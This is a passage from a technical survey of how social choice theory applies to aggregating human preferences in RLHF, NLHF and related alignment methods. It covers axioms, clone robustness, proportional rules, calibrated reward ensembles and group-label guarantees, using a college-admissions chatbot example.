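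Gölz and colleagues reply that high average utility is a minimum requirement, "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a model with a varied population. This is a fair reason to study the average first, particularly since standard training can fail even this test. But not everyone would accept that high average utility is necessary. Always giving grant information would leave no student below 0.4, and a company that follows the max-min rule would choose it over essay advice, even though it achieves only 65% of the best average. Separate guarantees for each group would answer the objection more directly, but they require group labels, which a later section discusses.

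### Axioms for reward learning

Social choice theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two of these axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the rule ranks the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

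Bradley-Terry training fails the second axiom even when the reward model can give each response any score. Majorities of the five students prefer essay advice to the overview and the overview to the Pell Grant response, but training ranks the overview first. Training can also fail the first axiom when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as an example based on the construction by Ge and colleagues shows.

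Suppose each response has a score for essay advice and a score for clarity. Response C scores 0 on both, B scores 1 on both, and A scores 2 for essay advice and 1 for clarity. Of the students, 60% value both features equally and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% want less essay advice, don't care about clarity, and rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote splits 60 to 40, so the fitted rewards of C, B and A are evenly spaced. The reward therefore rises as much from B to A, where only essay advice increases by a point, as from C to B, where both features do. Training therefore gives clarity a weight of zero.

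A slightly edited version of C has 0.01 less essay advice and 0.02 more clarity, and everyone prefers it to C. The fitted reward ranks it below C because it gives weight to essay advice and none to clarity. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each of the three responses so that the training data includes this unanimous vote, but the two versions of C differ so little that the vote hardly affects the weights.

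The same failure occurs with a wide range of loss functions. Training on majority decisions instead of individual votes restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only majority decisions can guarantee Pareto optimality with such rewards. They propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most head-to-head wins among those that a weighted sum could place there. It never reverses a unanimous preference. The rule needs only win rates, since a unanimous preference is a win rate of 100%.

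It is uncertain how much this matters for large reward models. Pareto failures come from limits on the reward function, and a large neural network is far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that with complete data on three responses whose features don't lie on a line, a weighted sum can produce any set of reward gaps, so Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality. But capping the size of the weights can cause the failure again, even with just one voter and three responses. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the original failure to richer kinds of reward function. These are all existence proofs, and Ge and colleagues say their goal wasn't to outperform existing training methods.

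A developer who prefers another voting rule could build it into training, choosing the rule openly instead of getting Borda by default. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions whose best fits correspond to different classical rules and identifies which axioms each one satisfies. In a review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that when training only encourages a property, the trained model may violate it without anyone noticing.

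### Near-duplicate responses

In an earlier example, adding three paraphrases of the overview moved essay advice ahead of it. To guard against such effects, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, require that when someone adds a response close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly equal rewards and no existing reward changes by more than a small amount. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training doesn't meet this requirement.

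To fix this, they weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Suppose the space is a square and the data contain responses at three of its corners. The corner between the other two gets a weight of 0.25, and the outer two get 0.375 each. If a near-copy is added beside one of the outer corners, the two versions share a weight of 0.42. The other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 for the other outer corner and 0.24 for the middle one. In the example with the five students, if the overview and its paraphrases share a third of the weight, the overview returns to first place with a weighted average win rate of 63%, against 57% for essay advice.

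Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward before near-duplicates were added, and art had the highest afterward. With weighted training, the rewards stayed roughly the same. The researchers caution that the test doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide as neatly by topic. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas a newly generated response usually appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single option.

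Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. In the cycle above, the overview had a probability of 20%. Suppose a paraphrase of it does equally well against the other two responses and beats the original with 50.1% of the vote. The whole 20% then moves to the paraphrase. The students would hardly notice, since the assistant still gives some version of the overview 20% of the time.

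### Limits of the voting analogy

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and coauthors, makes the general case for borrowing from voting theory. Developers who combine conflicting judgments are already using a voting rule, and social choice theorists have studied how such rules behave for decades. For example, Conitzer and coauthors observed that chatbot responses are often very similar and that Borda is sensitive to copies, a point Procaccia and colleagues later developed.

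Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, agree that the theory is useful but list several places where the analogy breaks down:

| | Elections | Chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Samples from an endless supply of prompts and responses |
| Votes | Each voter typically ranks every option | Each annotator compares a few pairs and may not represent the public |
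| Result | One or more winners | A score for any response, including new ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms or utility, for the options on the ballot | Performance on new prompts and responses |

Some axioms therefore need new definitions. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity to cover responses and people absent from the training data, and to allow it to ignore preferences too slight to matter. Other axioms, such as the rule that a majority's first choice must win, have no clear equivalent when the output is a set of scores. Dai and Fleisig also consider strategic voting less pressing when there are very many options, though Kleine Buening and colleagues later showed that a single annotator can do great damage under one existing method.

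Gölz and colleagues derive their distortion results for one prompt at a time, assuming enough votes to estimate every win rate. In real data, most prompts come with a single pair of responses and often a single vote. NLHF then depends on a model to predict win rates for pairs nobody has compared, and the distortion guarantee doesn't cover that model's errors.

The right rule may depend on the question. Dai and Fleisig cite the political theorist David Miller, who argued that Borda often works well but that some key moral decisions may call for majority rule. The company might use Borda to decide how the assistant explains a financial aid form, where a broadly acceptable answer is enough, and a majority vote to decide whether the assistant should comment on a student's politics. With either rule, the company could not tell whether the same students were losing every time.

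## Representing population shares without identifying groups

A rule that always picks one winner can shut out nearly half the population. If 51% of students prefer essay advice and 49% prefer grant information, the assistant gives essay advice every time, and a two-point shift in opinion would switch every answer to grant information. But a chatbot answers the same question thousands of times, so it can give each answer about as often as people favour it. Or the company can train several models that reflect different views and use each in proportion to its support. The aim is to reproduce how opinion is divided without finding out who holds which opinion.

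*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF and Nash learning (NLHF) both jump from one answer to the other in this way when there is no KL penalty. A penalty makes the change more gradual but doesn't guarantee a proportional policy. With $\tau = 1$ and an even reference policy, RLHF did reproduce the 80-to-20 split in the first section. Among the five students of the earlier sections, however, RLHF with the same settings would give the overview 51% of the time and the Pell Grant response 11%, although 40% of those students rank the overview first and none rank the Pell Grant response first.

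### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship, the simplest proportional rule, draws one person at random and gives the response that person likes best, so a response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. Nobody can gain by lying about their favourite, because a person's ranking matters only if they are drawn, and then naming their true favourite gets them the response they like best.

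The rule depends on first choices, and the plurality example showed that win rates don't determine them. The three populations below rank essay advice (E), the overview (O) and the Pell Grant response (P). In all three, O beats E with 55% of the vote, O beats P with 80%, and P beats E with 55%.

| Population | E first | O first | P first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% E > O > P, 35% O > P > E, 20% P > O > E | 45% | 35% | 20% |
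| 25% E > O > P, 20% O > E > P, 35% O > P > E, 20% P > E > O | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| 25% E > O > P, 20% E > P > O, 55% O > P > E | 45% | 55% | 0% |

Random dictatorship would give the Pell Grant response 20% of the time in the first population and never in the third. Kim and colleagues use a similar pair of populations to prove that no method based only on win rates can carry out random dictatorship.

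### Bounds on first-choice support

Win rates still limit how many people can rank a response first. Everyone who does so votes for it against every alternative, so their share of the population can't exceed the response's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues build their method on this bound:

1. Estimate the win rate $p(y,z)$ of every response $y$ against every alternative $z$.
2. Find each response's lowest win rate, $u(y) = \min_z p(y,z)$.
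3. Give each response a probability in proportion to its bound:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_{z} u(z)}.$$

For the win rates above, the bounds add up to 1.20.

| | Lowest win rate | Probability in the policy | Possible share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 0.45 | 0.375 | 25% to 45% |
| Overview | 0.55 | 0.458 | 35% to 55% |
| Pell Grant response | 0.20 | 0.167 | 0% to 20% |

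Without a KL penalty, RLHF and NLHF would both give the overview every time, because it has the highest Borda score and wins both of its majority votes. The proportional policy gives it less than half the time. The last column follows from the bounds, which add up to 1.20. The true shares must add up to 1, so no share can be more than 0.20 below its bound.

If $w(y)$ is the true share of people who rank $y$ first, then $w(y) \le u(y)$, and the formula for the policy gives

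$$\frac{\pi(y)}{w(y)} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sum_z u(z)}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $1/1.20$, or about 0.83. Every response therefore gets at least 83% of its proportional share, whichever population produced the votes. The company can compute this lower bound from the votes alone, so it knows how much to trust the policy.

With two responses, the bounds add up to 1 and the policy is exactly proportional. With many evenly matched responses, the guarantee is weak. Kim and colleagues consider $M$ responses that all beat one another 50% of the time. Any method must give at least one of them a probability of $1/M$ or less, and the win rates are consistent with half the population ranking that response first and the other half ranking it last. No method based on win rates can therefore guarantee every response more than $2/M$ of its population share, which is 2% when there are 100 responses.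 The lowest win rates of any two responses add up to at most 1, so all $M$ of them add up to at most $M/2$. The method's guarantee therefore never falls below $2/M$, and no method based on win rates has a better worst case.

### Axioms and misreporting

Kim and colleagues judge rules by four axioms. Monotonicity requires that a response never lose probability because someone ranks it higher. Pareto efficiency is the earlier condition on unanimous preferences, applied to probabilities instead of rankings. Population-proportional alignment requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction of its share of first choices. The fraction can depend on the population, as it does in the guarantee above. Population-bounded manipulability limits how much probability a response's supporters can gain for it by misreporting their rankings.

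| Rule | Monotonicity | Pareto efficiency | Proportionality | Bounded manipulation | Needs only win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (RLHF) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries (NLHF) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An example from the same paper, adapted here to the admissions company, shows what the fourth axiom prevents. Suppose 45% of students rank the responses E > O > P, 30% rank them O > E > P, and 25% rank them P > O > E, where E is essay advice and O is the overview. Under Borda, the overview wins, but the 45% can make essay advice win by falsely ranking the overview last. Under the proportional rule, the same lie only raises essay advice's share from 36% to 45%.

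The supporters of essay advice can't do better than that. The other students still vote for their own favourites, so no lie can push the bounds on the other responses below the shares of people who truly rank them first. If a response has a share $w$ of first choices and a lowest win rate $u$ when everyone is honest, its supporters can raise its probability to at most

$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \;\le\; \frac{1+w}{2}.$$

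For essay advice, the left-hand side is $0.45/(0.45+0.55)$, which is 45%. The simpler limit on the right is much looser, at 72.5%.

This limit covers only a response's own probability, not the effect on the others. The lie also lowers the probability of the overview, these students' second choice, from 44% to 30% and raises that of the Pell Grant response from 20% to 25%. With rewards of 10, 7 and 4 for their first, second and third choices, the students' average reward would rise only from 7.48 to 7.60.

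### Proportionality and majority winners

No rule can be proportional and also always choose a Condorcet winner. If 80% of students prefer essay advice to grant information, the Condorcet winner is essay advice. A rule that always chose it would give the other 20% nothing. The company can only choose a point between the two principles, and Kim and colleagues add an adjustable number $\lambda$ for this purpose:

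$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; u(y)\, e^{\lambda u(y)}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the proportional rule. As $\lambda$ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest bound. If there is a Condorcet winner, it has the highest bound, because its lowest win rate is above 50% and every other response wins less than 50% of the time against it. In the example with bounds of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.20, the policy with $\lambda = 10$ gives essay advice 23% of the time, the overview 76% and the Pell Grant response less than 1%.

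### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. In each of 50 runs, they sampled 100,000 pairwise comparisons and used them to compute a policy for recommending a film. They measured how often people preferred the recommendation to a film chosen uniformly at random. They also measured the policy's proportionality level, which is the lowest ratio of any film's probability of being recommended to its share of first choices. A level of 1 is perfect, and a level of 0 means the policy never recommends a film that some people rank first.

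| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, $\lambda = 0$ | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, largest $\lambda$ | 77.8% | 0 |

Proportionality lowered the win rate in this test, and the policy with $\lambda = 0$ beat a random choice only 60% of the time. But the new rule made misreporting less useful. On average, a film's supporters raised its probability by misreporting by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF, and less than 0.1 under the new rule with $\lambda = 1$.

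The average bound was 0.189, which Kim and colleagues describe as a meaningfully tight estimate. But 20 such bounds add up to about 3.8, while the true shares add up to 1. A company running such a system could guarantee each film only about 26% of its share, although the worst-served film got 49%. Loose bounds also help explain the low win rate, because the policy puts much of its probability on films that few people rank first.

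A chatbot has too many possible responses to list each one and look up its lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues therefore train a language model in two stages. The first stage trains a selector to find the opponent against which a given response has its lowest win rate. Whenever a response wins a comparison, training makes the selector less likely to choose the losing response as the winner's opponent. The second stage estimates each response's win rate against the selected opponent and trains the policy to match the formula. The method takes about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO.

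The method was tested on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with three sets of simulated preferences. In the first, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the other two, GPT-4.1 wrote and classified the responses, and 80% of the population preferred one kind of response while 20% preferred the other. One of these sets compared simple and expert explanations, and the other compared friendly and unfriendly replies. Each cell gives the win rate against the original model, followed by the proportionality level.

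| Preferences | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6%, 0.088 | 84.3%, 0.0003 | 85.7%, 0.000 |
| Expertise | 76.1%, 0.143 | 76.4%, 0.127 | 77.0%, 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0%, 0.501 | 85.3%, 0.364 | 84.8%, 0.379 |

These levels are low. With ten colours, the formula guarantees a level of at least 0.2, and a model that named colours uniformly at random would score at least 0.1, but the trained model scored only 0.088. With only two kinds of response, the formula would reach a level of 1. If the worse-served people in the expertise test were the 20% minority, a level of 0.143 means the model wrote for them about 3% of the time, hardly more often than DPO did.

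The level depends on the worst-served response, so neglecting one colour is enough to make it low. Training also penalised moving away from the original model, which may hardly ever have named some colours. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effect of $\lambda$ in the last two tests to errors in GPT-4.1's classifications, and call the results initial evidence. The rule is mathematically sound, but nobody has yet shown that a language model can be trained to follow it closely.

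### Pairwise calibration

A developer can also represent divided opinion with several reward functions instead of one policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train an ensemble, a short list of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_k$ that add up to 1. For each pair of responses, the ensemble predicts that the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ is the total weight of the reward functions that do:

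$$\hat p(a,b) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \omega_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(a) > r_j(b)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if its prediction $\hat p(a,b)$ equals the true win rate $p(a,b)$ for every pair. The calibration error is the average of $(\hat p - p)^2$ over prompts and response pairs, so an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

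Since win rates don't identify the groups behind them, Halpern and colleagues settle for any ensemble that reproduces the votes.

A short list of reward functions is enough to approximate the population shares well. Suppose we pick $k$ annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. For any pair of responses, the ensemble's prediction is then the result of a poll of $k$ people. If a share $p$ of the population prefers the first response, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one such ensemble must therefore have a mean squared error across pairs of at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 reward functions, this bound is 0.01, however large and varied the population is. The proof gives no practical method for finding these functions, since nobody observes an annotator's whole reward function.

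Finding a perfect ensemble is much harder. With a single prompt and $m$ responses, a perfectly calibrated ensemble of at most $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ reward functions always exists, or 46 for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find one in time polynomial in $m$ unless P = NP, even if it is given every exact win rate. Such an algorithm could also decide whether a population could produce a given table of win rates. A fast way to decide that would solve the classic hard problem of ordering items to violate as few of a given list of pairwise demands as possible.

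### Outliers in an ensemble

An ensemble can match the votes on average and still contain a reward function with extreme views, which would become a chatbot that most people reject. Halpern and colleagues measure how extreme a reward function is by how often it disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair. Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the lowest rate of disagreement that any reward function could achieve, and let $\varepsilon$ be the ensemble's calibration error. For any number $b \ge 2$, they call a reward function an outlier if its rate of disagreement is above

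$$b\,\Phi_{\min} + (b+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

One can prove that outliers make up at most $1/(b-1)$ of the ensemble's weight and that a developer can remove them without the error rising above $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{b-1}\big)^2$. The developer only has to compare each reward function with the ensemble's predictions and drop the ones that differ most.

This result is useful when people mostly agree. If $\Phi_{\min}$ is 2%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and $b$ is 11, then reward functions that disagree with people more than 34% of the time hold at most a tenth of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most 0.012. The result is almost useless in a divided population. In MultiPref, the majority on a pair averages 63% of annotators, so even a reward function that always sides with the majority disagrees with a random annotator 37% of the time. Any $b$ above 2.7 then puts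 the threshold over 100%, so no reward function counts as an outlier.

Removing outliers also works against the purpose of the ensemble. A reward function that describes the 5% of students who have unusual needs may be among the furthest from the average, and the procedure can't distinguish it from one that describes nobody.

### Training an ensemble

Because a perfect ensemble is out of reach, Halpern and colleagues build one greedily, adding a reward model at a time:

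1. Train the first reward model to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response.
2. For each pair, compute the residual $e(a,b) = p(a,b) - \hat p(a,b)$, which is the part of the vote that the current ensemble misses.
3. Train a new reward model $r$ to minimise the average of $\big(e(a,b) - \sigma(r(a) - r(b))\big)^2$.
4. Add it to the ensemble, choose new weights for all the models, and return to step 2.

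If 70% of annotators prefer a response with essay advice to the alternative, the first model will probably rank it higher too. The ensemble then predicts 100%, the residual is −0.3, and the next model can reduce the error by ranking the other response higher. Pairs on which annotators disagree therefore influence later models most.

The procedure needs choices from several annotators per pair, but not the annotators' identities. Developers who keep only the majority's choice lose the split among annotators, which the ensemble has to match. PRISM and Chatbot Arena are unsuitable because almost every prompt has only one judge. With only a few annotators per pair, the estimate of the true split is still noisy. When a population is evenly divided, the share estimated from four votes has a variance of 0.0625, so even a perfect ensemble would show an error of about that size. Halpern and colleagues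 proved that this noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so developers can still use the measured error to choose between ensembles.

Ensembles of eight models, each starting from Llama 3 8B, were trained on four datasets. In one of these, PersonalLLM, the annotators were ten existing reward models rather than people.

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Average share in the majority |
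|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The benchmark was the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve if it predicted a unanimous vote on every pair. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this on unseen prompts in all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

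That benchmark is easy to beat when people are very divided. On MultiPref, its error is at least $0.37^2$, or 0.137. Two opposite reward functions with equal weights would predict 50% on every pair and have an error of at most 0.065, although they contain no information about what anyone wants. On Reddit TL;DR, where majorities are large, the same two functions would have an error of at least 0.116, while the benchmark's is at most 0.08, so the result there is stronger evidence. A single reward model trained on the vote shares would be a tougher comparison, since its logistic output can also be an intermediate value such as 63%.

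Halpern and colleagues also checked whether the reward models differ from one another. Each model ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the researchers computed the correlation between the rankings for each pair of models. The correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.69 on MultiPref and from 0.22 to 0.50 on Reddit TL;DR, so the models clearly aren't copies. However, low correlations don't prove that each model represents a coherent point of view, because two models that ranked responses at random would also have a correlation near zero.

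### Ways to deploy an ensemble

Each reward function can train its own chatbot, which leaves the developer with several chatbots and one user. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use them, based on earlier work by Sorensen and coauthors:

- Show the user answers from all the chatbots, or merge them into one answer that covers the range of views. This suits advice and brainstorming, but every question requires a run of every chatbot.
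- Let the user state a preference and answer with the chatbot that fits it best. This suits personal assistants.
- Draw a chatbot at random according to the weights. Over many requests, the answers then vary as people's views do, which is most useful for creative work.

Drawing a chatbot at random according to the weights is random dictatorship with reward functions in place of people, provided that each chatbot reliably gives its own favourite response. A KL penalty makes this less exact because it can keep a chatbot from always giving its favourite. For example, if two chatbots with weights of 80% and 20% have different favourites among two responses, and each gives its favourite 90% of the time, the majority's favourite appears 74% of the time instead of 80%.

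A proportional mix of answers also doesn't guarantee each person a fair share. In the earlier example, well-off students value essay advice, the overview and the Pell Grant response at 10, 7 and 4, and low-income students value them at 0, 3 and 5. An 80–20 mix of essay advice and the Pell Grant response gives low-income students an average of 1, because they get the Pell Grant response only 20% of the time. Always giving the overview would give them 3. For these students, a merged answer or a choice of chatbot would be far better than a random draw.

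### Calibrated ensembles and real groups

A calibrated ensemble need not describe any group that exists. The three populations of students at the start of this section have the same win rates, so an ensemble that copies the third is perfectly calibrated for the first. In the first population, 20% of students rank the Pell Grant response first, but no reward function in that ensemble does, so a random draw from it would never show those students their favourite. The rule from Kim and colleagues uses the same votes but accounts for every population that could have produced them, so it gives the Pell Grant response 17% of the time. The drawback is that it would do so even if nobody ranked that response first.

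*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example with six chatbots on a public ranking. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the other, users form ten equal blocks with different rankings, all of which put f fourth. The two populations have identical win rates. If people try only the top three chatbots, a, b and c, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of the first see only chatbots they dislike.

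Haghtalab and colleagues address the problem by asking each user for several comparisons. They want a ranking in which no more than about $1/k$ of users prefer any one chatbot outside the top $k$ to all of the top $k$. For a fixed list of $k$ chatbots, their algorithm guarantees that this share is at most about $16/k$. The number of comparisons it needs from each user grows roughly in proportion to $k$. The guarantee is informative only when $k$ exceeds 16, but the method did considerably better than the guarantee in experiments based on LMArena data.

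Checking accuracy by group may not reveal the problem either. In an example from *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026), one group supports a first proposal and opposes a second, while another group does the reverse. A model that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups makes the groups look identical. Because it is equally inaccurate for each group, a standard fairness test finds no disparity. If the groups are the same size, the overall prediction is also perfectly calibrated.

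### Mistakes, copies and dangerous answers

Both methods treat every vote as a sincere preference. Kim and colleagues assume that each person has a strict ranking and always votes by it. If that assumption is wrong, even a small error rate can do a lot of damage. For example, everyone might prefer one good response to twenty bad ones, but annotators might mistakenly pick each bad one over it 5% of the time. The good response would then have a bound of 0.95, and the bad ones would have bounds of 0.05 each, which total 1. The assistant would give a bad response 51% of the time.

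Paraphrases also distort the shares. If the company adds an equally good copy of the overview to the earlier example, each version wins half of the comparisons between them, so each has a bound of 0.50. Together they get 61% of the probability, up from 46% for the single version. The company would therefore have to group similar responses before it could talk about their shares.

Some divisions of opinion shouldn't appear in the output however accurately a developer measures them. If 30% of annotators prefer a response with the wrong deadline for an aid application, an assistant that reproduces that share gives students the wrong deadline 30% of the time. Repeated sampling makes the problem worse for dangerous requests. If a chatbot gives harmful instructions 5% of the time because 5% of annotators favoured doing so, anyone who asks 14 times will probably get them.

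Zhang and colleagues found that some disagreement comes from unclear prompts. If half the annotators read a question one way and half another, an assistant that picks between the two readings at random will answer the wrong question half the time. It would do better to ask the student what they meant.

Halpern and colleagues accept that pairwise calibration may be unsuitable for highly contested or sensitive issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They add that frequent refusals make a chatbot less useful and that an apparently neutral answer can hide a slanted framing. The developer therefore has to decide which questions allow more than one acceptable answer, which the votes can't determine, before using any of these methods to divide the answers in proportion.

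## What group labels cost and what they buy

Many of the problems in earlier sections arise because developers never recorded certain facts, some of which are easy to record. Keeping a user ID requires no extra work from annotators, but having every group judge every pair of responses multiplies the number of judgments a developer has to buy. The table starts with the least demanding option.

| Record | What it asks of annotators | What it buys |
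|---|---|---|
| Two linked choices | Nothing extra | An estimate of how much reward gaps vary between people |
| Repeated questions | Judging some pairs twice | A way to separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency |
| A third response or an abstain button | More reading, or one more button | Evidence of opposed groups, or the share with no preference |
| Demographic or value questions | Disclosing personal facts | Guarantees and checks for each named group |
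| Judgments from every group on every pair | Several times as many judgments | The policy with the highest average reward |

### Correcting DPO with linked choices

Standard training ignores how much reward gaps vary from person to person, and this variance can't be estimated from anonymous votes. Shirali and colleagues estimate it from pairs of choices by the same annotator and use it to correct DPO. The developer only needs to know that the same annotator made both choices.

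The developer first trains a model on linked comparisons to predict how likely one person is to make any two given choices. Then the developer asks it about a single pair of responses, such as essay advice and grant information. Let $J_1$ be the predicted chance that a random student would pick essay advice in two separate judgments of the pair, and let $J_2$ be the chance that they would pick essay advice once and then grant information. The variance of the reward gap is approximately

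$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. The sum $J_1+J_2$ is the ordinary win rate, so the top of the fraction measures how much the probability of choosing essay advice varies between students. The bottom converts that variance into units of reward.

Suppose half of the students give essay advice a lead of 2 and the other half are indifferent, so the true average lead is 1. Essay advice wins 69% of the votes, from which standard DPO infers a lead of 0.80. Linking each student's choices would show that the same student picks essay advice twice 51% of the time, while two different students both pick it 48% of the time. Correcting for this difference raises the estimated lead to 1.01.

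Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in their simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle, where standard DPO had favoured the middle. The corrected version favoured the responses that the two outer groups liked best, as the best policy does. Multiplying the correction by a number greater than 1 brought the policy even closer to the best one, although the theory recommends exactly 1. They didn't try the correction on a language model, where the prediction model would have to estimate how a person answers the same question twice, using data in which each person mostly answers different questions.

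The formula also becomes unreliable when groups' preferences are far apart. In an earlier example, 60% of people preferred $x$ by 0.4 and 40% preferred $y$ by 1, so $y$ had the higher average utility but $x$ narrowly won the vote. If training starts from a policy that chooses $x$ and $y$ equally often, the correction increases $x$'s lead instead of reversing it.

### Having every group judge every pair

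Richer data allow an exact method. Suppose one member of each of $H$ equally large groups judges the same pair, and group $h$ has a reward gap of $\Delta_h$ in favour of response $a$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a person chooses $a$ are $e^{\Delta_h}$. The odds that everyone chooses $a$ rather than everyone choosing $b$ are the product of these, so

$$P(\text{all choose } a \mid \text{all agree}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Delta_h\Big).$$

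A unanimous vote therefore behaves like the choice of a single person whose reward gap is the sum of all the groups' gaps. Shirali and colleagues run DPO on the unanimous pairs alone and divide the inferred gap by $H$ to get the average. If 80% of the population is well-off and 20% is low-income, the admissions company could show each pair to four well-off students and one low-income student.

In the earlier example with summaries, two groups preferred medium to short by 1 unit of reward, and the third preferred short by 3. Medium won 50.3% of the pooled votes, although short had the higher average reward. If one person from each group compared the two, all three would agree only 9.4% of the time, but 73% of those unanimous votes would favour short.

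Shirali and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3 8B with prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. They replaced the human choices with those of three simulated groups, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. They then counted how often each trained model ranked two responses in the same order as the true average reward.

| Method | Anonymous choices | Unanimous choices |
|---|---|---|
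| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gain was 4.3 percentage points in both cases, or 368 more test pairs. But the comparison didn't hold the number of judgments equal. For each pair, the researchers drew new choices from the three groups until all three agreed, so the method got a usable label for every pair. A developer who pays people would pay for all the failed attempts too. If each group splits evenly and independently, the cost rises steeply with the number of groups:

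| Groups | Pairs with a unanimous vote | Judgments bought per usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 25% | 12 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 80 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5,120 |

The method keeps more pairs when the groups agree. If members of each of the ten groups choose a given response 90% of the time, about 35% of votes are unanimous. The method therefore discards the smallest share of pairs on the questions where pooling did the least harm.

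A better loss function can't recover the discarded pairs. Shirali and colleagues studied losses that, like DPO's, use a response only through its probabilities under the trained and reference policies. They proved that with more than three groups, any such loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which a group dissents. Divided votes are hard to use because their odds depend on each group's gap $\Delta$, while a single policy stores only the average gap. For example, if groups A and B choose one response and C chooses the other, the odds of that result against its exact opposite are $e^{\Delta_A+\Delta_B-\Delta_C}$, which can't be predicted from the average.

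Shirali and colleagues suggest a less direct method that uses every vote. The developer trains a reward model for each group, averages the models' scores, relabels the data with the average and runs DPO. The groups no longer have to judge the same pairs, but the developer has to train and store several models and still needs to know each annotator's group.

### Guarantees for named groups

Developers can also use group labels to protect each group separately. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the earlier results on distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Nash learning (NLHF) limits distortion only for the population as a whole, while the paper's method, GLHF, achieves the same limit for every group on a list the developer writes in advance.

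The groups can overlap, which makes the problem harder than running NLHF once per group. A student might be low-income, rural and the first in the family to apply to college, but the assistant can give that student only one answer at a time. With ten groups, treating each combination of memberships as its own group would create up to 1,024 separate learning problems. GLHF keeps one set of response probabilities for each named group. When a student arrives, it combines the sets for that student's groups, then updates them after a single comparison.

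The result is that no fixed mix of responses beats the policy by much in a vote among any group's members. Brodkey and colleagues measure this by the largest average margin, meaning wins minus losses, that any such mix could achieve. The bound on the margin for group $k$ shrinks roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,\log K}{T\,p_k}},$$

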